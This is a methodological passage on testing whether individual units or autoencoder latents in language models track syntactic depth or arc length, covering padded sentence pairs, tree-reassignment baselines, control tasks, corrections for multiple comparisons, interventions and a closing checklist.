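One probing study varied arc length alone by putting adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs add distance without adding another noun that the probe could confuse with the subject. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. To vary depth instead, the study used nested relative clauses, and accuracy fell even though the innermost subject and verb were always adjacent.

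A third set contained right-branching sentences, such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where every subject is equally close to its verb. Accuracy on these generally declined with depth but partly recovered at the end of the sentence. Within nested sentences, however, accuracy was highest for the deepest subject-verb pairs because they were also the closest together, so distance apparently mattered more than depth for these probes.

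The nested sentences leave a gap, because each extra clause also moves the innermost pair three words later. A unit that tracks position would respond to the nesting just as a depth unit would. Padding the shallower sentence fixes this:

- The old and tired cat that the fox protects moves.
- The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves.

"Protects" is the ninth word in both sentences, and the four words before it are also identical. Its constituent depth is 5 in the first sentence and 8 in the second, and its dependency depth is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. If a unit's activation in a left-to-right model differs between these two occurrences, the difference cannot be due to position or to any sequence of up to five words ending at "protects".

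A unit that passes a test on doubly nested sentences could still be responding to the number of nouns so far, or to the strangeness of double nesting, which people rarely write and find hard to understand. Constructed sentences also tend to reuse a few patterns and a small vocabulary. A unit should therefore pass the test in several constructions and also follow the syntactic signal in ordinary text.

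### Reassigned trees

For ordinary text, a simple way to find out what score position alone would produce is to swap each sentence's tree for that of another sentence with the same number of words. You then compute the signal from the swapped trees and score the unit against those values. Each run swaps the trees for all sentences at once, and you can repeat it perhaps 1,000 times with new partners.

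The borrowed trees preserve how the signal usually rises and falls in sentences of each length and the similarity between neighbouring words' values, but they break the connection between each sentence's words and its own tree. If $k$ of $N$ reassignments score at least as high as the real trees, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$.

The chance level may be far from zero. The depths of the two eight-word sentences in the table correlate at 0.42, so a unit that tracked depth perfectly in the first sentence would score 0.42 with the second sentence's tree. Shuffling the depths freely within each sentence would instead give an average of 0, which would make a unit that tracks position look syntactic.

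This test's one serious weakness is that borrowed trees put determiners, nouns and verbs in the wrong places, which also breaks the connection between syntax and word identity. A unit that detects "the" would easily do better with the real trees than with borrowed ones. Subtracting each token's mean activation before the test removes much of this advantage. Borrowing trees only from sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech would remove more, but few long sentences have such a match.

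### Control tasks and neighbouring words

A probe can also score well without syntax by memorising during training which label each word usually has. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary, gave every occurrence of the word that label, and trained the same probe on these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In part-of-speech tagging, they found that linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, but more selective.

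*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a difficulty with this measure. It tested a probe that steers a language model with a trained prompt. The probe got 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score for real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. The control score is probably high because the model's vectors contain word identity, which a probe can use to look up a random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike language. For example, the task gives "love" the same label everywhere, so pure memorisation is the best way to solve it.

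The objections are good reasons not to rank probes by selectivity. They matter less when judging a claim that a signal matches syntax, because word identity is the alternative explanation that needs to be measured. A high control score means that looking up words could explain much of the result, wherever the information about the words came from.

A hypothesis function has nothing to train, so it can't memorise labels, but picking the best of thousands of latents is a kind of training. A fair control is to give each word a fixed random depth and search the latents again. If the best one reaches 0.30 on random depths, a best score of 0.35 on real depths is unimpressive.

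The same idea works for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's intermediate states would let it answer a question directly. Early states did so more often, so position alone was informative. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The equivalent for syntax would be to shuffle depths among words at the same position in different sentences. This is simpler than reassigning trees, but it loses the similarity between the depths of neighbouring words.

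Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from its vector. They argue that if the vector contains the neighbouring words, a probe could learn the syntactic task from them, even if the model never represented any syntax. In their view, simpler probes and stronger baselines help estimate how hard a task is to learn, but can't establish what kind of structure the vectors contain.

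This is a strong objection to probes that read a whole vector. It's weaker when we compare a single unit with a fixed signal, because one number can't store the identities of several neighbours and there is no classifier to work out a tree from them. But the unit may still be a simple function of nearby words. Pairs such as the two sentences with "protects" answer that part of the objection, since the nearby words are the same.

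### Sentences as the unit of testing

Words in a sentence aren't independent, so a significance test that treats them as independent will find far too many matches. Reassigning trees avoids this because it moves whole sentences. Resampling whole sentences gives the uncertainty of the score, as it does for correlations between signals, but resampling whole documents is safer if each contributes several sentences.

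Generated sentences need even more caution, because a thousand sentences from one template are close to being one observation. Repeated runs on the same sentences don't help. Li and Kim fitted each probe 100 times on random samples from the same sentences and compared the accuracies with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. With that many runs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. They sensibly also required a lead of at least 5% over the probes trained on shuffled labels. They chose this margin because the two kinds of probe differed by less than 3% at a point in the sentence before anything ungrammatical had appeared.

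#### Thousands of latents, many signals

The Gemma autoencoders that Ma and colleagues used have 16,384 latents. Testing each latent against ten signals takes 163,840 tests, and about 8,200 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0000003. The Holm-Bonferroni version, which Li and Kim used, relaxes this threshold slightly after each significant result. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

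A test with 1,000 tree reassignments can't produce such small p-values directly, because its minimum is 1/1,001. Recording the highest score across all latents and signals in each reassignment solves the problem. A real score that exceeds 95% of those maxima is significant after correction for the whole search. Overlap between signals makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary, and this method accounts for that overlap.

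In a large text, even a weak correlation can pass a correction for multiple comparisons. If the standard error is 0.02, a correlation of about 0.10 passes the Bonferroni threshold, though a unit with that score hardly tracks the signal. The size of the score matters more than whether it passes, and the best of 163,840 scores is nearly always an overestimate. Choosing the latents on one set of sentences and reporting their scores on another corrects for this. Every variant tried counts as part of the search, including shifted signals and different versions of depth.

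### From correlation to intervention

A unit could pass all of these tests and still be a by-product of some other computation, with a value that later layers never use. Only changing the unit's value and observing the effects can show that later layers use it.

Lakretz and colleagues took this further step by setting to zero the few units with unusually large weights in the depth regression. The network then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects when another noun stood between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets". In four of five such tests, accuracy fell significantly more than in 1,000 random removals of the same number of units, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.052). This comparison is important because damaging any part of a network may reduce its accuracy.

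The most interpretable of these units didn't follow depth closely. Its activity rose from the subject to the main verb and then dropped abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. This is closer to a signal for an arc whose second word hasn't appeared yet. The unit also had exceptionally strong connections to two others that stored whether the subject was singular or plural. So the search for depth had found a syntactic unit, but depth was the wrong description of it.

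It is uncertain how general this is. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on an Italian network, again found units that store grammatical number, but didn't search for the syntactic ones because suitable resources were lacking. Both networks are recurrent, and transformers may organise the same task differently.

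An intervention should also test a specific prediction. The padded sentence "The old and tired cat that the fox protects moves" needs only a full stop after "moves". If a unit represents depth and the model uses it, replacing the unit's value at "protects" with its value from the doubly nested sentence should make the model expect another verb after "moves". A general drop in accuracy would be much weaker evidence.

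Even a change in the expected direction can be misleading. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a latent that only detects the word "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, which makes the output look more reflective. Similarly, strengthening a latent that only detects "that" could produce more relative clauses even if the latent doesn't represent clauses.

### A checklist for a claimed match

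- The score comes from ordinary running text and from sentences that played no part in choosing the unit.
- The signal still improves predictions after position (as categories), sentence length, the word and its neighbours.
- The unit's value changes with the signal when the word stays the same.
- The real trees score clearly higher than trees from other sentences of the same length.
- Overlapping syntactic signals, tested on the same words, fit less well.
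- Constructed pairs that hold position and nearby words constant give the predicted difference, in more than one construction.
- The p-value treats sentences as the units and covers every latent, signal and variant in the search.
- For any claim that the model uses the signal, changing the unit has a specific, predicted effect that changing random units doesn't have.
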